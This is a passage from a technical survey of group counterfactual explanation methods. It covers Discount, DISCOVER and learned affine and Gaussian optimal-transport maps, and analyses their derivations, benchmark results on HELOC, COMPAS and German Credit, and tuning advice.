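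Suppose many people start at $x=0$, the model's score is $x^4$, and the target score is 1. The score is flat at 0 and the input distance is zero, so the gradient of $Q$ is zero for every $\eta$. The theorem's conclusion already holds, although nobody's score has changed. The starting noise moves people off this point, but the slope nearby is so small that the stopping rule may end the run.

Cao and colleagues also state that if the problem has a solution, minimising $Q$ at some fixed $\eta$ will find it. Their proof treats the minimiser as a continuous function of $\eta$, but in this example it jumps. The best choice is for everyone to stay at 0 when $\eta$ is below about 0.48, and to move to 0.90 or further when it is above that. If $U_x=0.6$ and $U_y=0.45$, moving everyone to 0.77 satisfies both constraints, but no value of $\eta$ makes this the minimum. At the jump, near $\eta=0.48$, staying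 and moving to 0.90 tie. A solver could then meet the thresholds by moving two thirds of the people to 0.90 and leaving the others at 0, because both constraints concern averages over the group.

### Discount in tests

Cao and colleagues tested Discount on HELOC and COMPAS with a neural network, a radial basis function network (which scores an input by its distance from a set of centres) and a support vector machine (SVM). For each model, they drew test inputs that the model placed in class 0 and used Discount to look for a set of counterfactual inputs that the model would place entirely in class 1. The figures are averages over ten runs.

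| Dataset and model | Method | Validity | Transport distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, neural network | Discount | 0.981 | 0.202 | 632 |
| | GLOBE-CE | 0.962 | 8.521 | 5.3 |
| | DiCE | 0.796 | 0.324 | 7,235 |
| HELOC, SVM | Discount | 1.000 | 0.342 | 244 |
| | GLOBE-CE | 1.000 | 13.72 | 4.8 |
| | DiCE | 1.000 | 0.514 | 5,767 |
| COMPAS, neural network | Discount | 0.976 | 0.130 | 125 |
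| | GLOBE-CE | 1.000 | 8.007 | 4.4 |
| | DiCE | 0.939 | 0.406 | 503 |

Discount moves the population much less than GLOBE-CE, but takes about 30 to 120 times as long. Ley and colleagues designed GLOBE-CE partly for speed. AReS, the rule-based method, was also fast, but its validity never exceeded 0.184.

Discount has an advantage on transport distance because that is the quantity it minimises. The cost measure from AReS counts moves between bins of each feature. GLOBE-CE was designed to keep this cost low, and it does best for the HELOC neural network, with 3.3 against 18.4 for DiCE and 22.9 for Discount. Cao and colleagues also report the maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the difference between populations, which none of the methods minimises. Discount and GLOBE-CE have similar scores on HELOC (0.036 and 0.039 for the neural network). But GLOBE-CE scores 0.039 for all three HELOC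 models, while its transport distance ranges from 2.9 to 13.7, so the measure seems insensitive to how far people have moved.

Cao and colleagues give no error bars because they consider the differences clearly substantial. This is reasonable for 0.202 against 8.521, but less so for 0.202 against 0.324. With the radial basis function network, Discount reached a validity of 0.962 on HELOC and 0.912 on COMPAS, while DiCE reached only 0.174 and 0.001. DiCE searches for each person separately, and its 99.9% failure rate on COMPAS suggests a problem with its settings or with flat gradients, so we can learn little from these two comparisons about the merits of a joint search.

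They also tried using the risk scores of a very low-risk group as the target, instead of "everyone in class 1". For 100 applicants in the German Credit loan dataset, Discount reduced the average predicted risk from 31.3% to 17.5%.

### Editing a few rows at a time

A tree ensemble's output is constant between split points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits. Preprocessing that rounds or bins the inputs has the same effect on an otherwise smooth model. Gu and colleagues therefore keep the objective, the confidence limits and the rule for $\eta$, but replace the gradient step with a search.

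DISCOVER first divides the objective among the rows of the sample. With the matchings fixed, person $i$ contributes

$$q_i=\frac1n\Bigl[(1-\eta)\,\frac1N\sum_k\bigl(\theta_k\cdot x_i-\theta_k\cdot x'_{k(i)}\bigr)^2+\eta\,\bigl(f(x_i)-r_i\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

and these per-row impact scores add up to $Q$. In each iteration DISCOVER edits only the $k$ rows with the highest scores. If the target scores for the three applicants are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their output contributions at the start are 0.053, 0.030 and 0.083. With $k=1$, DISCOVER begins with the applicant on 3, who already has the highest score but is furthest from the matched target.

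The impact score measures how much a row adds to the discrepancy, but not how easily an edit can reduce it. A row whose important features cannot change may stay at the top of the ranking and use up the budget. If no candidate improves on the current list, the scores stay the same for a given $\eta$, and DISCOVER selects the same rows again.

For the selected rows, DISCOVER generates $M$ candidate lists, changing up to $h$ features per row. For numerical features, it draws a direction from a cone around a guidance direction, takes a step of random length, and clips the result to each feature's valid range. For categorical features, it represents each category as a point with random coordinates, moves that point, and draws a new category, favoring those nearby. Because the coordinates are random, nearby categories may have nothing in common.

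DISCOVER then computes $Q$ for every candidate and for the unchanged list, and keeps whichever has the lowest $Q$. $Q$ therefore cannot rise within an iteration, although it can rise between iterations when $\eta$ changes. After the last iteration, DISCOVER returns the list only if it satisfies the same two confidence limits as in Discount.

### Where the guidance points

The guidance direction is $-g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the squared sliced distance between the current and factual inputs. It does not use the model. Following it reduces this distance, so it pulls people back towards the factual population. At the start, the current and factual inputs are identical, so $g$ is zero and the guidance has no direction. Later, $g$ is also zero for any row that still matches its own starting point in every projection.

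If the cone's half-angle is below 90 degrees, every sufficiently small step inside it reduces the input distance. Any improvement in the outputs must come from the sideways part of a step, a long step or a change of category. These moves are chosen without using the model, so progress on the outputs depends on selecting the candidates that happen to improve them.

Gu and colleagues' ablation on five datasets fits this account. On German Credit, full guidance lowered the input distance from 0.163 to 0.113 but made little difference to the output distance (0.043 with guidance, 0.042 without). It also made little difference to the output distance on COMPAS (0.028 with, 0.029 without) and HELOC (0.060 with, 0.057 without).

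The main text describes this ablation as a test of which features DISCOVER may edit, and the table labels the last variant "No editing". The appendix instead describes the four variants as full, numerical-only, categorical-only and no guidance. The appendix must be right, because the last variant comes about as close to the target as the others, and unedited inputs could not.

On German Credit, guiding only the numerical features gave the lowest input distance, 0.104. Guiding only the categorical features gave 0.189, which is worse than no guidance. Random category positions would explain this pattern, although some of the intervals overlap.

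### DISCOVER against the other methods

Gu and colleagues compared the methods on two differentiable models (an SVM and a neural network) and three tree ensembles (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM). Each cell gives the input distance followed by the output distance, and lower is better for both.

| Dataset and models | Discount | DISCOVER | DiCE | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, differentiable | 0.093 / 0.158 | 0.068 / 0.147 | 0.112 / 0.227 | 20.5 / 0.009 |
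| HELOC, differentiable | 0.120 / 0.138 | 0.014 / 0.190 | 0.022 / 0.164 | 1.60 / 0.117 |
| German Credit, differentiable | 0.021 / 0.521 | 0.047 / 0.103 | 0.055 / 0.110 | 231 / 0.008 |
| COMPAS, trees | – | 0.059 / 0.141 | 0.067 / 0.238 | 0.354 / 0.248 |
| HELOC, trees | – | 0.051 / 0.160 | 0.070 / 0.232 | 6.66 / 0.114 |
| German Credit, trees | – | 0.012 / 0.229 | 0.012 / 0.364 | 0.030 / 0.361 |

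DISCOVER does best on tree ensembles. It beats DiCE on both distances for all three datasets, though only barely on the input distance for German Credit. On HELOC, GLOBE-CE has a lower output distance than DISCOVER (0.114 against 0.160), which contradicts Gu and colleagues' statement that DISCOVER has the lowest output distance in every non-differentiable setting. But GLOBE-CE's input distance is about 130 times as large, so an analyst who cares about both distances would still choose DISCOVER.

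With differentiable models, DISCOVER has no clear advantage over Discount. On HELOC, Discount has the lower output distance, 0.138 against 0.190, and DISCOVER has the lower input distance. On German Credit, both rankings are reversed. Each result is an average over only two differentiable models, and the 80% interval for Discount's output distance on HELOC, 0.138 ± 0.107, includes DISCOVER's 0.190.

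The ranking of the methods also changes with the model. In a separate comparison on COMPAS, Discount had a lower output distance than DISCOVER for the SVM (0.167 against 0.235). For the neural network, DISCOVER had the lower output distance (0.099 against 0.160), but its input distance was more than twice Discount's. The comparison also included NICE and MAPOCAM, which search for individual counterfactuals without gradients. For the SVM, MAPOCAM had a lower output distance than DISCOVER (0.172 against 0.235) but a higher input distance (0.272 against 0.076).

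DISCOVER's trade-off between input distance and output distance depends heavily on its settings. In the tests of $h$, its output distance for a random forest on HELOC was between 0.013 and 0.029, far below the average of 0.160 for tree ensembles in the main comparison, but its input distance was higher. A method that looks worse on one distance may therefore just balance the two differently.

### How many rows and features to edit

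Gu and colleagues tested editing $k=3$, 10 and 20 rows in samples of 50 people, using an SVM and XGBoost on four datasets. Editing three rows gave the lowest output distance in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest input distance in six. For XGBoost on German Credit, the output distance rose from 0.003 at $k=3$ to 0.081 at $k=20$, and the input distance from 0.086 to 0.253. For XGBoost on the cardiovascular data, editing ten rows gave the lowest output and input distances. Many of the intervals are wide, with only three random seeds per setting.

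The advantage of small $k$ probably comes from DISCOVER accepting or rejecting each candidate as a whole. When a candidate changes 20 rows at random, the harmful edits can cancel the helpful ones, and the selection step cannot separate them.

Changing more features per row had a more consistent effect. Raising $h$ from 1 to 8 lowered the output distance for both models on all four datasets. It also raised the input distance on COMPAS and HELOC.

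Sample size has the largest effect on running time. On COMPAS with LightGBM, a run took 35 seconds for 25 people and 499 seconds for 200, while raising $k$ from 1 to 10 added only 6 seconds. Each candidate requires a fresh sort along every direction. But only $k$ rows have changed, so an implementation can store the model outputs for the other rows and avoid most model calls.

### Settings to try first, and signs of failure

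COLA's *Counterfactual Explainers*, the documentation of a Python package that includes Discount, lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 |
| Directions | 10 |
| Trimming constant $\delta$ | 0.15 |
| Input and output thresholds | 0.4 and 0.02 |
| Interval for $\eta$ | 0.15 to 1 |
| Maximum iterations | 100 |

The package's Discount works only with PyTorch models. The documentation lists a step size `tau`, but the learning rate controls the update.

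The default trimming constant $\delta$ is too small for small samples. It has to exceed the shift in the confidence band, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the default does so only with at least 82 people for the outputs and 134 for the inputs with ten directions. For 50 people, the sample size in Gu and colleagues' experiments, $\delta$ should be about 0.25, which leaves out half the ranks. Code that fills in the missing ends of the band with the smallest and largest sampled values will still produce a number, but not a valid confidence limit.

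A sensible first run fixes $\eta$ at 1 and ignores the input distance. If the outputs don't approach the target, loosening $U_x$ won't help. If the outputs do approach it, a few runs with other fixed weights show how the two distances trade off, and the analyst can choose thresholds from the resulting curve. For DISCOVER, $k=3$ and $h$ between 2 and 4 are reasonable starting values, but a small $k$ requires more than a handful of iterations because DISCOVER has to reach every row that needs to change.

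When Discount returns nothing, the history of $\eta$ helps find the cause. If $\eta$ stays at its upper end and the output distance barely falls, the model is probably flat around the factual inputs, as a neural network often is where its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Matching log-odds instead of probabilities can restore a usable gradient. If the output constraint holds but the input limit stays above its threshold, the interval may have narrowed around a high weight. A restart with a smaller $\kappa$ is then worth trying before concluding that the thresholds are incompatible.

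In DISCOVER, the warning signs are that an unchanged list is repeatedly selected as the best candidate and that the same few rows stay at the top of the impact ranking. More candidates or a wider cone may help, unless those rows cannot change. Plotting $Q_x$ and $Q_y$ separately also helps, because $Q$ can fall while the search is only undoing earlier edits.

A list that passes both limits may no longer pass them once it is converted back into real records. Gradient steps can leave a yes-or-no column at 0.4, and rounding it may return the person to class 0, so the analyst should round first and then recompute the outputs and both distances. The analyst should then repeat the run from several random starts, because different populations can produce very similar predictions. Cao and colleagues found four such populations of blood-pressure readings in the cardiovascular data by changing only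 $U_x$.

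## Learning a map with few parameters

Discount and DISCOVER return counterfactuals only for the inputs they were given, so they have none for an applicant who arrives later. Valero-Leal and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead learn a function that takes the features of any member of the group and returns a counterfactual without a new search. They use an affine map, or a mixture of a few affine maps, so that the function is simple enough to fit and interpret.

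### From moved points to an affine map

The method starts from the one-to-one problem of Carrizosa and colleagues, which has $nd$ unknowns for $n$ people with $d$ features, or 10,000 for 1,000 people and 10 features. If the model is a logistic regression, a probability of at least 0.8 requires a score $w\cdot x'+\beta$ of at least $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$. This constraint is linear, so the problem is a convex quadratic program.

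Using data about Boston houses, Carrizosa and colleagues tried two ways of linking the counterfactuals in a group. The first penalises the number of features changed anywhere in the group. For ten houses, this changed two features, whereas penalising the number of features changed for each house separately changed five across the group. The second limits how far apart similar houses may end up. In a random forest, this limit reduced the distance between two counterfactuals from 0.51 to 0.46.

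Valero-Leal and colleagues replace the free points with

$$x'=Ax+b ,$$

where $A$ is a $d\times d$ matrix and $b$ is a common shift. There are now $d^2+d$ unknowns, which is 110 for 10 features, however large the group is. With a linear score, the average squared movement is a quadratic function of these unknowns and the approval constraints are linear, so the problem remains a convex quadratic program.

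For a linear model, the individual counterfactuals already have this form. If every refused applicant must reach the score $t$, the nearest-point formula becomes

$$x'=\Bigl(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\Bigr)x+\frac{t-\beta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

An affine map with no other constraint therefore reproduces the individual answers and puts everyone on the boundary. It also gives the correct individual answer for new people, so generalising to them is trivial here. The learned map differs from individual search only if the analyst limits how much the map may compress the group, restricts $A$ further, or uses a non-linear model.

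### When an affine map is optimal

A symmetric matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite if $v\cdot Av\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. In that case, $Ax+b$ is the gradient of the convex function

$$\varphi(x)=\tfrac12\,x\cdot Ax+b\cdot x ,$$

and no other pairing of the same people with the same destinations has a lower total squared distance. This holds for finite lists as well as for smooth populations. Write $T(x)=Ax+b$. By convexity, $\varphi(x_j)\ge\varphi(x_i)+T(x_i)\cdot(x_j-x_i)$ for any two people. Suppose we reassign the destinations, so that person $i$'s destination goes to person $\sigma(i)$. Adding up the inequalities with $j=\sigma(i)$ cancels the values of $\varphi$ and leaves

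$$\sum_i T(x_i)\cdot x_i\ \ge\ \sum_i T(x_i)\cdot x_{\sigma(i)} .$$

The total squared distance is a constant minus twice such a sum, so the original pairing is at least as good as any other.

A general $A$ may also rotate or reflect the group, which moves people further than necessary. Peyré factors any square matrix as $A=SO$, where $O$ is a rotation or reflection and $S=(AA^\top)^{1/2}$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite. If the group follows a standard Gaussian distribution, $O$ leaves that distribution unchanged, so $Ax$ and $Sx$ produce the same population, and $Sx$ does so with the smallest possible mean squared distance. For example, a quarter turn of a standard Gaussian in the plane moves people by a mean squared distance of 4, although leaving everyone in place would produce the same population.

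Valero-Leal and colleagues describe any map that minimises the average squared movement as an optimal transport map. This is true when the points can move freely and only have to be approved, because any better pairing could reach the same destinations with less average squared movement. But the better pairing may not be affine, so an affine map needs a symmetric positive semidefinite $A$ to guarantee optimality. This condition also reduces the number of unknowns to $d(d+1)/2+d$, or 65 for 10 features. It guarantees only that the pairing is optimal, and the destinations may still be farther away than necessary.

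### The Gaussian formula

Suppose that the factual group is Gaussian with mean $\mu_P$ and covariance $\Sigma_P$, and that its counterfactuals should be Gaussian with mean $\mu_Q$ and covariance $\Sigma_Q$. A symmetric $A$ turns the covariance into $A\Sigma_PA$, so we need $A\Sigma_PA=\Sigma_Q$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma_P^{1/2}$ on the left and on the right gives

$$\bigl(\Sigma_P^{1/2}A\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\bigr)^2=\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2} .$$

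Taking the positive square root and solving for $A$ gives the optimal map:

$$A=\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2},\qquad b=\mu_Q-A\mu_P .$$

Its cost is

$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\bigl(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With one feature, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, and the cost is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

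Few real groups are Gaussian, but the formula for the average squared distance moved under an affine map is still exact, because that distance depends only on the group's mean and covariance. Peyré also shows that no plan between two populations with these means and covariances can achieve a smaller average. A skewed group remains skewed after the move. The Gaussian assumption matters when an analyst uses it to predict what share of the moved population the model will approve.

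The formula for $A$ requires $\Sigma_P$ to be invertible. It isn't if everyone in the group has the same value of some feature, or if a category has a 0–1 column for each of its possible values, because those columns always add up to 1. *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (2025) shows that an optimal map between two Gaussians always exists in at least one direction, which depends on how many dimensions each Gaussian spans. An affine map can flatten a three-dimensional group into two dimensions, but not the reverse.

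In a counterfactual problem, $\mu_Q$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are unknown, and the equation $A\Sigma_PA=\Sigma_Q$ is not a convex constraint. Valero-Leal and colleagues replace it with the requirement that

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_P&\Sigma_PA\\ A\Sigma_P&\Sigma_Q\end{pmatrix}$$

be positive semidefinite, which is equivalent to requiring that $\Sigma_Q-A\Sigma_PA$ be positive semidefinite. The objective contains $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Q$, so minimising it shrinks $\Sigma_Q$ until the difference is zero and the original equation holds. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which reliable solvers exist.

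This program has $d(d+1)+d$ unknowns because both $A$ and $\Sigma_Q$ appear in it. If $\mu_P$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the group's own sample values, eliminating $\Sigma_Q$ turns the objective back into the average squared movement. With the same constraints, the Gaussian and symmetric affine problems therefore have the same solution. The Gaussian objective is faster to evaluate because it doesn't sum over all $n$ people.

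### A worked example

Let the factual group have mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(1,4)$, and let the counterfactual group have mean $(3,1)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$. The first feature's standard deviation has to double and the second's has to halve, so

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=(3,1),$$

and a person at $(1,2)$ goes to $(5,2)$. Moving the mean costs $3^2+1^2=10$, and changing the two standard deviations costs $(2-1)^2+(1-2)^2=2$, for a total of 12.

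Suppose the model approves anyone with $x_1+x_2>2$. After the move, the sum has mean 4 and variance 5, so the model approves about 81% of the population, compared with 19% before. Shifting everyone by $(2,2)$ gives the sum the same mean and variance, and so the same approval rate, at a transport cost of 8. The transport cost of reaching the original target is 4 higher. Shifting the mean by $(3,1)$ instead of $(2,2)$, the shortest shift that raises the sum by 4, adds 2. Changing the distribution's shape adds the other 2, but leaves the variance of the sum at 5 and so does not change the approval rate.

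| Map | Mean cost | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| To the given target | 12 | 81% |
| Shift by (2, 2) | 8 | 81% |
| Shift by (2.84, 2.84) | 16.1 | 95% |
| Halve the spread along the score, then shift by (1.92, 1.92) | 8.0 | 95% |

The last map has $A=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.25\\-0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$. It reaches 95% at about half the cost of a pure shift, because squeezing the low scorers closer to the rest means the whole group needs a smaller shift. Squeezing further would lower the cost, down to 4.5 when everyone lands on the boundary. The analyst has to limit the squeezing explicitly to prevent this collapse.

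### Limiting the distortion

Valero-Leal and colleagues combine the upper and lower bounds on spacing from the income example into a bi-Lipschitz constraint on the map:

$$\frac1k\,\lVert x-y\rVert\ \le\ \lVert T(x)-T(y)\rVert\ \le\ K\,\lVert x-y\rVert ,\qquad k,K\ge 1 .$$

When the counterfactual points are free, the lower bound on distances is not convex. Suppose two people start one unit apart and $k=1$. Placing their counterfactuals at 1 and 0 is allowed, and so is −1 and 0, but averaging the two solutions puts both people at 0, which violates the bound. A solver that moves in a straight line between allowed solutions can therefore violate the bound along the way. General affine maps have the same problem, because the identity and a mirror reflection both preserve every distance, but their average flattens the group onto the mirror.

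For a symmetric positive semidefinite $A$, the constraint reduces to

$$\frac1k\,I\ \preceq\ A\ \preceq\ K\,I ,$$

which means that $A$ stretches distances along each of its principal axes by a factor between $1/k$ and $K$. If two matrices satisfy this condition, so does their average, because $v\cdot Av$ lies between $\lVert v\rVert^2/k$ and $K\lVert v\rVert^2$ for both. The constraint is therefore convex. Requiring $A$ to be positive semidefinite excludes the reflections that caused the trouble, and they were wasteful anyway. It also replaces a check on every pair of people, of which there are 499,500 in a group of 1,000, with one condition on a $d\times d$ matrix.

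When $k=K=1$, the only symmetric positive semidefinite choice is $A=I$, so the map shifts every input by the same vector. At $k=K=1.01$, the tightest setting in the experiments, every stretching factor lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so a map with 65 parameters has little more freedom than a shift with 10.

The constraint also limits changes in density. If $p$ is the density of the factual group and $q$ that of the counterfactual group, then $q(T(x))=p(x)/\det A$, and therefore

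$$\frac{1}{K^d}\,p(x)\ \le\ q(T(x))\ \le\ k^d\,p(x) .$$

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, because that number is the exponent. With $k=K=1.5$ and 10 features, the density around a person can rise or fall by as much as a factor of 58, even though no distance between two people changes by more than half.

Shifting every input by the same amount preserves the group's density exactly but may still move everyone into a region with no real people. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, compares AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE with one group by how likely their counterfactuals are under the data distribution. The results vary widely for all three, which *CEL* attributes to the difficulty of keeping diverse inputs close to the data with a single transformation.

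### Maps with fewer parameters

An analyst can restrict $A$ further. The table lists the options for a linear classifier, with parameter counts for 10 features and, in the first row, 1,000 people.

| Map | Optimisation problem | Unknowns | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free points | Quadratic program | $nd$ | 10,000 |
| General affine | Quadratic program | $d^2+d$ | 110 |
| Symmetric positive semidefinite affine | Semidefinite program | $d(d+1)/2+d$ | 65 |
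| Diagonal affine | Quadratic program | $2d$ | 20 |
| Gaussian | Semidefinite program | $d(d+1)+d$ | 120 |
| Commuting Gaussian | Quadratically constrained program | $2d$ | 20 |
| Scaled Gaussian | Quadratic program | $d+1$ | 11 |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | Semidefinite program | $3(d(d+1)+d)$ | 360 |

The first two rows have no distortion constraint. Adding the two-sided one makes both problems non-convex.

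A diagonal map treats each feature separately, with a rule such as "halve your debt and add 2". It is the easiest to state, but it cannot make the advice on debt depend on income. A commuting Gaussian map treats each of the group's principal axes separately, and these axes usually combine several features. It is called commuting because $\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q=\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P$, which holds when the two covariances share their axes. If $\lambda_j$ and $\nu_j$ are the factual and counterfactual variances along axis $j$, the map stretches that axis by $\sqrt{\nu_j/\lambda_j}$, and the change of shape adds $\sum_j(\sqrt{\nu_j}-\sqrt{\lambda_j})^2$ to the transport cost. The worked example is a commuting case, since both covariances are diagonal.

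A scaled Gaussian map changes the spread equally in all directions, so $\Sigma_Q=h\Sigma_P$ for one number $h>0$ and $A=\sqrt h\,I$. The square root in the cost formula becomes

$$\bigl(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,h\Sigma_P\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}=\sqrt h\,\Sigma_P ,$$

so the change of spread costs

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_P+h\Sigma_P-2\sqrt h\,\Sigma_P\bigr)=(\sqrt h-1)^2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P .$$

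The preprint's main text gives the sum of these two factors, but its appendix derives their product. The sum cannot be right, because it equals $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P$ at $h=1$, where the group's shape doesn't change and the term should be zero.

In the worked example, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P=5$, so halving the spread in every direction has a transport cost of 1.25. Halving it only along the score has a transport cost of 0.625 and the same effect on the approval rate. The scaled map reaches 95% approval at a total cost of 8.6, compared with 8.0 for a map that shrinks the spread only along the score, because a single scale factor also changes directions that don't affect the decision.

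### Mixtures for groups with several clusters

One affine map suits a group that forms a single cloud. If the refused applicants include students with no savings and retirees with no income, Valero-Leal and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture and give each component its own map $A_jx+b_j$. Component $j$ of the source always goes to component $j$ of the counterfactual group with the same weight $w_j$, and the total cost is

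$$\sum_j w_j\,W_2^2(P_j,Q_j) .$$

This sum is an upper bound on the true squared distance between the two mixtures. The true distance has no explicit formula (*Slicing the Gaussian Mixture Wasserstein Distance*, 2025), so Delon and Desolneux, in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2019), allow only plans that are Gaussian mixtures. The best unrestricted plan is generally not a Gaussian mixture, so the restricted distance is usually larger, as *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) points out. Delon and Desolneux bound the gap by a term that depends on the components' covariances, so the gap is small when each cluster is tight.

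Valero-Leal and colleagues restrict the plan further by fixing which component maps to which. Their formula would give a cost of 4 for swapping two clusters of the same weight and shape that are 2 units apart, even though the swap would leave the population as a whole unchanged.

The distortion limit is also weaker for mixtures. Valero-Leal and colleagues apply it strictly to each $A_j$, but for the whole group they apply it only to an average of the maps. Suppose one component shifts people by 5 and the other by 1. Each map preserves distances, and so does their average. But two nearly identical people on opposite sides of the line between the clusters end up about 4 units apart. An analyst who chose the method so that similar people would get similar advice should check the people near that line.

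### Tests on 15 datasets

Valero-Leal and colleagues tested the maps on 300 groups from 15 tabular datasets with 5 to 54 features. The classifier was a regularised logistic regression, and each counterfactual had to have a probability above 0.8 for the opposite class. They set $K=k$ and tried values from 1.01 to 5. They fitted each learned map on 90% of a group and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times. They scored the pointwise baselines on the same people whose counterfactuals they had computed.

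The dense maps (symmetric affine and full Gaussian) had at most 1.7 times the best method's cost in 90% of cases. Diagonal and commuting maps had at most 2.3 times that cost in 80% of cases, and the scaled map had the highest cost of the new methods. Valero-Leal and colleagues call the extra cost negligible in their abstract. This is fair at $K=5$, where the dense maps had less than 1.1 times the cost of individual counterfactuals. With strict limits, they report an increase of about 30% and call it modest.

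As $K$ grows, the cost of the dense maps approaches that of individual counterfactuals. This is expected for a linear classifier, because the individual solution is itself a symmetric affine map. A diagonal or scaled map usually cannot represent that solution, however large $K$ is.

The main comparison was with the pointwise problem under the two-sided distortion limit. With each run capped at 30 minutes, the solver failed to converge in about 35% of cases, mostly under the tightest limits. Where it converged, its solutions had a lower cost than those of all the new maps. An exact solution to the pointwise problem can never be worse than an affine map fitted to the same people, because the map's outputs are among the solutions the problem allows. The learned maps are therefore valuable because they are reliable and fast, and can be applied to people who were not in the fitted group.

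The measured distortion was milder than the limits allowed. For the dense maps, the greatest compression of any pair levelled off at about 0.85 of the original distance, even at $K=5$. The map could still compress some directions by more than 15%. For example, if a map shrinks distances along the score to a fifth and leaves the other directions alone, a pair separated at 60 degrees to the score direction keeps 87% of its distance. With many features, few pairs line up with the score, so the average pair can look undistorted even when the differences that matter to the classifier have almost vanished.

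Average validity on unseen members stayed above roughly 0.85 but fell as the distortion limit loosened. The scaled Gaussian map kept it close to 1 throughout. That map makes a person's new score a positive multiple of their old one plus a constant, so an unseen member fails only if they start with a lower score than everyone in the fitted group. If they come from the same population as the $n$ fitted members, the chance of that is at most $1/(n+1)$, or 1% for a group of 99. A dense map can weigh the features differently from the classifier, so unseen members who start with higher scores can fail too. Loose limits also let the map place people just above the threshold, where a small misfit is enough for refusal.

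Individual search was the fastest method in 80% of the experiments and the scaled map in the rest. These are the slowdowns relative to the fastest method, each covering 80% of experiments:

| Method | Times slower than the fastest |
|---|---|
| Maps with few parameters | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | 105 |
| Free points, upper distortion limit only | about 1,250 |
| Free points, both limits | almost 60,000 |

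Valero-Leal and colleagues treat running time as a secondary result because none of the implementations is fully optimised. They also had to use a different solver for the non-convex problem, but software differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Some of the classifiers were weak. On the eye-movements dataset, the logistic regression had a cross-entropy of 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 of random guessing. Such a model gives nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, so reaching 0.8 can require a move far outside the data. When the whole group has to move that far, the shift they share makes up most of the transport cost, and the methods look more alike than they would with a stronger classifier.

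### Search without access to the model

For nonlinear models, Valero-Leal and colleagues suggest an evolutionary search, which needs only the model's outputs. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, to find a set of solutions with different trade-offs between transport cost and distortion, so the analyst did not have to choose $K$ in advance.

All the new maps did better than the pointwise baselines, but their ranking was nearly the reverse of the earlier one. Diagonal and scaled maps did best, while the symmetric affine map and the three-component mixture did worst. A random search works much better with 11 or 20 parameters than with several hundred. The Gaussian maps also beat their affine counterparts, even though the two forms can describe the same solutions, so how a map is parameterized affects how easily the search finds a good one.

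This experiment used logistic regression, with the coefficients hidden from the search. It shows that the maps work when the model is a black box, but not how they perform when the decision boundary is curved. Suppose a model approves anyone at least 2 from zero, and the group has members at −1, 0 and 1. Individual counterfactuals send the outer two in opposite directions, at a mean cost of 2. The best increasing affine map sends all three to the same side, at a mean cost of 4.7 if they may collapse to one point and 6.4 with $k=2$. The extra cost comes from applying one such map to people whose nearest approved regions lie in different directions.

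## Choosing between samples and parameters

A plan computed from samples could send those people in opposite directions, because it has a separate entry for every pair of source and destination. But it gives no destination to anyone outside the sample, and with many features it may be far from the best plan for the whole population. A map with few parameters avoids both problems if its form is right, but more data will not correct a wrong form.

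### The two formulations side by side

The table is for $n$ refused and $m$ accepted people with $d$ features. The counts are for $n = m = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$.

| | Finite-sample | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | Entries of the plan, or coordinates of the moved people | Parameters of a map or distribution |
| How many | $nm$ entries (1,000,000) or $nd$ coordinates (10,000) | 11 for a scaled map, 65 for a symmetric affine one |
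| Growth | With the number of people | With the number of features |
| Assumption about form | None | The right map belongs to the chosen family |
| Statistical error | Order $n^{-1/d}$ from three features up | Order $n^{-1/2}$, plus a bias if the family is wrong |
| New person | No answer without an extension | An answer at once, but perhaps not a valid one |
| Categorical features | Destinations can be real records | Fractional values, unless each category has its own map |

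A linear-programming solver that returns a corner of the feasible region leaves at most $n+m-1 = 1{,}999$ of the million entries positive and the rest zero.

The statistical error matters only if the samples stand for larger populations. If a housing office has 200 applicants and 200 flats to match, there is no larger population to estimate, so the plan has no statistical error. The label problem has no target to estimate. In output matching, the target is a distribution of scores, which is one-dimensional however many features the inputs have. The slow rate in the table is therefore mainly a problem for input matching, where both populations have $d$ features.

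Affine maps can fail on categorical features even with unlimited data. Suppose 20% of refused applicants and 50% of accepted ones own a home, coded as 0 or 1. The increasing affine map that matches the mean and variance is $0.5+1.25(x-0.2)$, which sends non-owners to 0.25 and owners to 1.5. Rounding to the nearest valid code returns everyone to their original value, so the share of owners stays at 20%. A transport plan can reach 50% by changing three eighths of the non-owners to owners, which no function of this one feature can do. Valero-Leal and colleagues tested their maps only on datasets with numerical features, so their results don't address this problem.

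### How fast the errors shrink

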